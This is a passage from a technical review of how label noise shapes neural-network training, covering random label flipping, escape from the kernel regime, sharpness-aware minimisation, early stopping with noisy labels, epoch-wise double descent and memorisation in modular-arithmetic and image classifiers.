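Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, asked whether fresh random label flips can also stop a network from memorising input noise. They used the signal–noise patch model, with labels that are correct before flipping and a signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}$ of at most about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples. The hidden units use a squared ReLU, so each signal or noise coefficient grows at a rate proportional to its size, which makes it grow exponentially from a small initial value.

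The synthetic run used 200 examples, 2,000-dimensional patches, 20 hidden units per class and a learning rate of 0.5. The squared length is 4 for the signal and about 500 for a noise patch. Without label flips, a noise coefficient initially grows by about 6% per step under the update rule, and the signal coefficient by 5%. A unit's initial response to a noise patch is also typically 11 times its response to the signal. The network therefore fits the training set through the noise patches, and the gradient fades before the signal coefficient has grown much.

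With random label flipping, the signal and noise coefficients again both grow exponentially at first. The noise coefficients then reach the level at which true and flipped labels balance, and oscillate within a constant range. Huang and colleagues proved that the signal coefficient keeps growing exponentially until it is large enough to determine the predictions.

| | Ordinary gradient descent | Fresh flips |
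|---|---|---|
| Training loss, theorem | falls as low as desired | stays at a constant level |
| Test error, theorem | at least 24% | at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$ |
| Training loss, synthetic run ($p=0.1$) | near zero | oscillates around 0.5 |
| Test accuracy, synthetic run | poor | improves steadily |

Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the dimension of a patch. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, the initial weights to be small, and the learning rate to be at most of order $1/(\sigma^2d)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the input noise. The flip rate must be below a small constant but high enough for the number of flips to be predictable. For a suitable target loss, learning the signal takes about $1/(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ times as long as ordinary gradient descent takes to fit the training set.

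In a second set of runs, Huang and colleagues varied $\mathrm{SNR}$ from 0.03 to 0.10 and the number of examples $n$ from 100 to 700. Ordinary gradient descent failed when $\mathrm{SNR}$ was below roughly $1/\sqrt n$, while fresh flips gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range. Flip rates of 30% and 40% also helped, as did adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the labels.

### The signal needs steps of a certain size

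The balance between true and flipped labels does not explain why the signal keeps growing, because once an example's updates cancel on average, it stops strengthening the signal as well as the noise. With very small steps, the logarithm of the signal coefficient grows by $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times the total growth in the logarithms of one class's noise coefficients, so the signal stops growing when those coefficients do.

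Larger steps break this tie through the shrinkage that HaoChen and colleagues describe. Each noise coefficient depends on the flips of a single example, so random multiplication keeps shrinking it, and the average push must stay slightly positive to hold it in place. Many examples push the signal coefficient at once, and the random parts of their pushes mostly cancel. It hardly shrinks, so the small positive push makes it grow. For the synthetic run, this gives growth of about 0.06% per step, or roughly threefold over 2,000 steps.

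This is hard to reconcile with the theorem at very small learning rates. The theorem sets no minimum learning rate, and its training time scales as $1/\eta$, whereas an effect that depends on $\eta^2$ needs about $1/\eta^2$ steps. The synthetic run doesn't resolve the conflict, because it used a learning rate about 250 times $1/(\sigma^2d)$ and a dimension far below $n^2$.

Label smoothing would be a useful comparison for random flipping. It trains on a fixed mixture of the true and opposite labels, which gives the same average gradient without the randomness. Huang and colleagues note that networks can still train differently under the two methods, but their experiments compare flipping only with ordinary gradient descent.

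### Out of the kernel regime in a two-layer network

In the model of HaoChen and colleagues, each weight acts on its own input. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with two trained layers, in which $m$ hidden units feed a single output. The initial weights follow NTK scaling, so ordinary training stays in the kernel regime. Each step uses one example and adds $\pm\delta$ to its label.

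Take one hidden unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$, and let $e$ be the network's error on the altered label. A gradient step gives

$$w' = w-\eta e\,a\,x,\qquad a' = a-\eta e\,(w\cdot x)$$

Squaring and subtracting gives

$$\|w'\|^2-a'^2 = \|w\|^2-a^2-\eta^2e^2\big[(w\cdot x)^2-a^2\|x\|^2\big]$$

Under gradient flow the last term vanishes, so the difference between the two squared sizes never changes. With finite steps, the difference usually falls. Initially $w$ has length about 1 and $a$ is only about $1/\sqrt m$, so in a wide network the bracket is usually positive. The random labels push $a$ back and forth, but it stays small, so $w$ has to shrink.

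Once the network nearly fits the true labels, $e$ is about $\pm\delta$, and the squared length of $w$ falls by a fraction of about $\eta^2\delta^2$ per step. At $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=1$, the squared length takes 10,000 steps to fall by 63%. Halving either the learning rate or the label noise quadruples the number of steps needed. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the effective training time. Without label noise, $e$ goes to zero and the shrinking stops. When Zhang and colleagues switched the noise on and off every 5,000 steps, the weights shrank only while it was on.

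When all the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the average update becomes

$$w' \approx w+\eta a\,\theta^*,\qquad a'\approx a+\eta\,(\theta^*\cdot w)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true linear solution. The two layers now reinforce each other, but only along $\theta^*$. The hidden units therefore line up with the true solution (or point the opposite way), as they do after a small initialisation.

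### Gaps in the two-phase proof

Zhang and colleagues proved that every hidden unit leaves the kernel regime by step

$$T_1=\frac{384\sqrt{\log m}}{\delta^2\eta^2\sqrt m}$$

They count a unit as having left the kernel regime once its weights have moved by more than $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the network's width. At a width of 10,000, that is a change of about 1%, much less than it takes to learn useful features.

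The proof that the weights keep shrinking replaces the output weights' real updates with an artificial random process. In this simplified version, the mean squared length of the hidden units' weights falls to $\sqrt\eta$ or below within $1/\eta^2$ steps. The alignment proof assumes that the length itself is at most $\sqrt\eta$, and it uses gradient descent without label noise. For $\eta=10^{-4}$, the first proof guarantees a typical length of at most 0.1, but the second requires at most 0.01. The two proofs therefore do not cover one continuous training run.

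The conditions are also far from those used in practice. Zhang and colleagues require a learning rate of at most $C^{-96}$ for a large constant $C$, and even with $C=2$ the limit would be about $10^{-29}$. The alignment phase requires at least $1/\eta^2$ examples, enough for the inputs to vary almost equally in all directions. With that much data, only one linear function fits all the true labels, so a network in the kernel regime would find it too. The analysis explains how label noise changes the features, but it does not prove that the new features generalise better. HaoChen and colleagues and Li, Wang and Arora do show that label noise can improve generalisation, in simpler models with fewer examples than input dimensions.

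### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flat regions of the loss without changing any labels. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Earlier work found that this amplifies SGD noise, so Zhang and colleagues conjectured that SAM would act like label noise.

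In their synthetic task, SAM also shrank the hidden units' weights before aligning them with the true solution. In a Wide ResNet, the loss under SAM moved away from the linearised network's loss, while the loss under ordinary gradient descent stayed close to it. They prove no theorem about SAM. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* offers a different explanation of SAM's resistance to fixed wrong labels. It argues that SAM amplifies the gradients of correctly labelled examples more strongly in the directions where wrong labels dominate, which slows memorisation.

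### Tests on photographs and digits

The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer that are either linear, or have fixed output weights and are trained on data whose signal and noise are perpendicular. In a deep classifier, many layers change together, and the signal can take a different form in every image. Experiments are needed to tell whether the same mechanism operates there.

Huang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, using the full dataset at every step for 5,000 epochs. Flipping a new random 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy at every noise level, and the improvement grew as the noise increased. This matches the theory's prediction, but other methods that limit memorisation could produce the same pattern.

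An experiment with 100 images of the digits 0 and 1 came closer to testing the mechanism. The images had added noisy borders, so signal and noise could be measured separately. Flipping labels reduced the ratio of memorised noise to learned signal. A similar test with images of aeroplanes and cars also favoured flipping. However, the separation between signal and noise was built into the images in both tests.

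To test whether label flips move a network out of the kernel regime, Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on just 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without flips, its loss followed that of the linearised network. With flips, it no longer did, and the first layer's weights shrank markedly. The shrinking weights are better evidence of leaving the kernel regime than the change in loss, because the linearised network was trained without flips, and flips might have changed its loss too.

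In their larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fresh random 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels flipped throughout training. The network gained around 1.5 percentage points in test accuracy and kept more of its accuracy after pruning (removing parts of the network). They did not show that it would have stayed in the kernel regime without the flips, so the gain might not have come from leaving that regime.

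## Must a large network stop early when some labels are wrong?

The argument for early stopping assumes that a network learns the signal before it fits the wrong labels, and that fitting those labels then worsens its predictions on new data. Both assumptions hold in the theories of one-hidden-layer networks by Han and colleagues and by Montanari and Urbani. In experiments from 2026, the second assumption failed in large, deep image classifiers, and both failed in networks that learned arithmetic.

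### Random labels on photographs of cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* tests the second assumption on CIFAR-10. The training set has 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles, each labeled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss. The test set has 2,000 new cats and dogs.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, two residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28, and a convolutional network whose features stay fixed at their random initial values. They used three sizes of each, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per example. They trained every network on squared error for 1,500 epochs, using SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and batches of 128 images, and repeated each run with about 30 random seeds.

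As the usual argument predicts, the test error of the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower trainable networks fell at first, then rose as they fitted the random labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting the random label of every automobile, and it hardly rose afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore propose, as an empirical hypothesis, that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random.

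The fixed-feature network had far more opportunity to overfit than the others, because it trained for up to $10^{12}$ full-batch steps while they took 82,500 small-batch steps. The two-layer network is a fairer comparison because it trained for as many epochs as the deep networks, and it still got worse.

### Changing the training recipe

The automobiles might make memorisation unusually harmless, because a network could treat them as a separate group and leave its handling of cats and dogs alone. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs instead. They also varied the training procedure:

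| Change | Settings | Result for large, deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels on cats and dogs | 20% of the training set | best test error after fitting all random labels; with squared error, some networks then got visibly worse |
| Optimiser | half the learning rate, SGD without momentum, or Adam | smaller late rise in test error than in small or shallow networks |
| Loss and schedule | cross-entropy with data augmentation; the rate rises, falls 100-fold by epoch 400, then stays constant | test error levels off and stays near its best value for up to 2,000 epochs |
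| Batch size | 128 to 1,024 | little late rise |
| Training set size | 1,536 to 9,216 images | little late rise |
| Share of random labels | up to 80% | little late rise |

The results on training set size and share of random labels come from a single ResNet, trained for at most 400 epochs in each run. Test error levelled off at very different values across these runs, so random labels can still reduce accuracy. Raising the share of random labels also leaves fewer correct labels to learn from, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The controls show only that stopping earlier would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

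A network can also fit every random label without interpolating in the strict sense. An output of 0.1 classifies an example as $+1$, but the squared error reaches zero only when the output is exactly 1. In the main experiment, the squared error was still positive and slowly falling at epoch 1,500, so test error could have risen with further training.

### What benign overfitting leaves open

A model can fit wrong labels and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) point out that interpolation still may not be the best choice, because the same model might predict better with a penalty on its weights that stops it from fitting every label.

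The Rules-and-Facts model is a simple setting for studying this question. Inputs are random vectors with $d$ coordinates. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follows a linear rule, and the rest are set by coin toss. Farné and colleagues call the random labels "facts" because some exceptions are worth memorising, such as "went" as the past tense of "go". They analysed the solution at the end of training under different penalties. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová removed the penalty and tracked a fixed kernel throughout training.

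### How a fixed kernel can fit exceptions harmlessly

Their kernels depend on the inner product of two inputs, $k(x,x')=\psi(x\cdot x'/d)$, and each input has squared length $d$. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so $x\cdot x'/d$ is close to 0. For an input compared with itself, it is exactly 1. Apart from a constant that does not affect the errors in the limit, only two numbers therefore matter:

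$$k_1=\psi'(0),\qquad k_*=\psi(1)-\psi(0)-\psi'(0)$$

The first is the strength of the kernel's linear part, which is shared across inputs and can learn the rule. The second is the height of an extra spike in the kernel when an input is compared with itself. The spike lets the model fit an exception by adjusting its output on that training example without affecting the others. It also has almost no effect on predictions for a new input, which is nearly perpendicular to every training input.

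Behaviour during training depends on the ratio $R=k_1/k_*$. When the model has fitted every label exactly, its predictions on new inputs are those of linear ridge regression with penalty $1/R$. A tall spike fits much of each label, so the linear part responds less to the noise, as it would under an explicit penalty.

The best penalty for a linear predictor is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. Here the best linear fit explains a share $a^2=2(1-\varepsilon)^2/\pi$ of the labels' variance and leaves $1-a^2$ unexplained. The best penalty is $(1-a^2)/a^2$, so the critical ratio is

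$$R_c=\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1}$$

$R_c$ is about 0.69 with 20% random labels and about 0.19 with 50%. More noise requires a taller spike relative to the linear part. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that training without an explicit penalty has three cases.

If $R$ is above $R_c$, the built-in penalty is too weak. Test error reaches a minimum during training and then rises, so early stopping helps.

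If $R$ is below $R_c$, the built-in penalty is already too strong. Test error keeps falling until interpolation, but another kernel would have done better.

At $R=R_c$, the built-in penalty has exactly the right strength. The interpolating solution has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family can reach at any stopping time.

The number of examples per dimension and the size of the random initial output affect only how much early stopping helps, not the threshold.

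### A worked example

The learning-curve formulas give the following values when there are as many examples as input dimensions, 20% of the labels are random and the output starts at zero. Time is in units that set the strength of the linear part to 1.

| Time | Random labels still misclassified, $R=10$ | Test error, $R=10$ | Test error, $R=0.69$ | Test error, $R=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after the start | 17.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
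| 0.5 | 9.9% | 31.0% | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 31.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| interpolation | 0% | 33.9% | 30.9% | 31.5% |

At $R=10$, stopping near time 1 saves three percentage points. Most of the harm comes after time 2, when the model already classifies more than 99% of the randomly labeled examples as labeled, and is caused by pushing the outputs the rest of the way to exactly $\pm1$. For this kernel, an experiment that ended once all those examples were classified as labeled would miss most of the harm. This is why it matters that the neural-network runs ended with squared error above zero.

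The critical kernel's advantage is that it doesn't require choosing when to stop. Its final error is only about 0.01 points lower than the best error at $R=10$, so stopping at the right time would do almost as well here. An explicit ridge penalty can close this gap, but the model then no longer fits every label exactly. The gap between the two kernels is larger if the initial output is random instead of zero.

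In this notation, the common RBF kernel is $\psi(r)=e^{-\beta(1-r)}$, and changing $\beta$ moves a model between the cases. A larger $\beta$ makes the kernel narrower. The three ratios in the table correspond to $\beta\approx0.19$, 1.59 and 3.74. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová simulated the full RBF kernel on artificial data and found close agreement with the predicted curves.

They also trained RBF kernels on 3,072 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles. Test error rose late in training for some kernel widths and hardly at all for others. The kernels that gained little from early stopping were not always the most accurate, as the theory predicts for ratios below the critical one.

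### From fixed kernels to deep networks

The theory shows that label noise alone does not make early stopping necessary. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how feature learning, depth or width would bring a network to the critical ratio. The networks' curves resemble the one for the critical kernel, but the theory also predicts a curve without a late rise for every ratio below the critical one. Showing that a network is close to the optimum would require measuring its learned kernel.

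The theorem also doesn't cover real images. It allows the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others, but only if the rule's direction is unrelated to those directions. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels of MNIST and CIFAR images lie mostly along the kernel's top eigenvectors, which is the kind of alignment the theorem excludes. The threshold could therefore be different for real images.

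There is some evidence that learned features help. Farné and colleagues report that, on a similar CIFAR-10 task, better recall of the random labels meant lower accuracy on the rule when the kernel was fixed. The features of deeper networks greatly reduced this trade-off. This fits the idea that deep networks learn a more favourable kernel, but it does not explain how.

### Test error that rises and falls again

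Even when test error rises, it may fall again. In epoch-wise double descent, first reported for deep networks in 2019, test error falls, rises and then falls a second time during a single run. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes a regime in which longer training reverses overfitting. This violates a third assumption behind early stopping, that test error has only one low point. Stopping at the first rise in validation error would miss the second fall.

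One explanation is that the total error is a sum of U-shaped curves with minima at different times. Suppose the network learns a fast pattern with eigenvalue 1 and a slow one with eigenvalue 0.01, and that a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes the following error after an effective training time $\tau$:

$$B\,e^{-2\lambda\tau}+N\,(1-e^{-\lambda\tau})^2$$

The first term is the part of the signal that the network has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has fitted. Let the fast pattern have $B=1$ and $N=0.6$, and the slow one $N=0.05$. The total error then depends on how much signal the slow pattern carries:

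| Effective training time | Total error, slow pattern with $B=0.5$ | Total error, slow pattern with $B=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both curves have a second descent. Training to the end gives the lowest error in the first column, but the best time to stop in the second column is still near time 1. We therefore can't tell from a second descent alone whether stopping early would have been better.

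*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) proposes this explanation and reports a case like the one in the second column. A five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise went through double descent, but training still had to stop at the lowest test error for the network to perform well. This result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whose larger four- and six-layer networks gained little from early stopping. Their task had only two classes, and their networks and training settings were also different, but no experiment has isolated which difference matters.

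Network size also affects whether the second descent appears within a given training time. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Only the networks wide enough to interpolate the training data had a second descent within 4,000 epochs. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* found that smaller networks can also have a second descent, so size may affect how long it takes more than whether it can happen.

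Whether a large network must stop early also depends on the amount of noise. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, analysed a solvable model and concluded that double descent requires a minimum amount of noise, but that early stopping remains effective above a second, higher level. Deleting slowly learned features from the inputs removed double descent but worsened generalisation. Changing the training dynamics also removed it, and generalisation was at least as good as with standard training.

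*Two Speeds of Learning* examines a network's internal features during double descent. As test accuracy fell, the last hidden layer's features got worse. When accuracy recovered, the last layer's kernel was more closely aligned with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. Throughout, a separate linear classifier trained on the same features predicted the true labels better than the network's own output layer did. Removing the label noise eliminated the double descent and these effects. The recovery in test accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the network had stopped adapting to the wrong labels.

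### Arithmetic with wrong answers

The first assumption fails in Liu and Lu's *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. Its networks, which used the full training set at every step, began to fit wrong answers before correct ones. In the main task, addition modulo 113, a network with one hidden layer trained on half of all possible sums, usually for 200,000 epochs.

Liu and Lu explain this by comparing how much one step reduces the loss per example in each group. Suppose 95 labels are correct and 5 are wrong, and the total gradients of the two groups have squared lengths of 100 and 25. Suppose also that the gradients partly oppose each other, with an inner product of $-10$. One step then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $(100-10)/95\approx0.95$ per correct label and $(25-10)/5=3$ per wrong one. The loss per example falls faster for the wrong labels because there are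 so few of them. With small random batches, each step contains different wrong labels, so this advantage weakens or disappears.

The same study reports a similar order on MNIST, but guessing can account for that result. After one epoch with 5% wrong labels, the network's output matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network that outputs the true digit 2.9% of the time outputs one of the other nine digits 97.1% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine, it will match about $97.1/9=10.8\%$ of them without having memorised anything. By the second epoch, accuracy was 46.3% on correct labels and 6.5% on wrong ones, close to the 6.0% expected by the same calculation. For addition modulo 113, the chance of guessing a wrong label is below 1%, so guessing cannot explain how quickly the network fitted the wrong answers.

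The second assumption also fails for the arithmetic networks. They quickly fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, but their test accuracy improved substantially only much later, as in grokking. Stopping when they began to memorise would have ended training before they learned the rule.

Memorisation still hid the rule in the final predictions, but filtering the weights by frequency recovered it even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Two further tests support the idea that the weights contained the rule. After training, Liu and Lu replaced the ReLU function with a squared one, or with a mirror image of ReLU. The network then reproduced fewer of the wrong training answers, while its accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved. They also filtered the output weights of a small transformer. The share of wrong training answers it reproduced fell from 100% to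 36.8%, and its test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

The filter works only because it is already known that periodic weights solve this task. A more general method, which kept the hidden units with the greatest potential influence on the output, improved test accuracy much less. The rule was spread across many units that also contributed to memorisation, so removing whole units could not cleanly separate the rule from the memorisation.

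### General features in networks that have memorised

In ordinary image classifiers, test accuracy can fall without the network losing its general features. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, AlexNet on a small version of ImageNet, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They randomised between 0% and 100% of the training labels.

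At regular points in training, they tested how well each layer's features predicted the true labels of new images. For each class, they found the main directions in the features of the training images with that label, whether or not the label was correct. They then assigned each test image to the class whose directions were closest to its features. This test, called a probe, never uses the correct labels of the mislabelled training images.

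In most cases with partly random labels, the accuracy of the network and the probe rose together to an early peak. The network's accuracy then dropped sharply, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers dropped less and levelled off higher. The early peak agrees with the usual order of learning. The probe's smaller drop contradicts the assumption that a network loses its general features when it memorises wrong labels, although the nonlinear features in Montanari and Urbani's model are lost in this way.

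The probe can work because wrong labels are scattered across classes. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are random, then 28% of the images labelled "cat" are still cats, and each of the other nine classes makes up only 8%. Cats are therefore the largest group and can determine the main direction. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same corrupted labels usually did worse than the probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest this is because training also pushes it to fit the wrong labels.

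Some of the probe's accuracy does not come from training, since it scored well above chance on networks with random weights. With many random labels, the probe on the early layers of ResNet-18 was more accurate before training than the network itself was at its early-stopping peak. A high probe score is therefore evidence of learned features only if it exceeds the score before training.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also built a simpler probe with one direction per class, which can replace the weights of a network's output layer. In most cases, this replacement raised the test accuracy of networks that had memorised wrong labels, without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, where it often lowered accuracy, especially when fewer labels were random. When they replaced the weights at epoch 40 and then resumed training on the corrupted labels, many networks lost part of the improvement.
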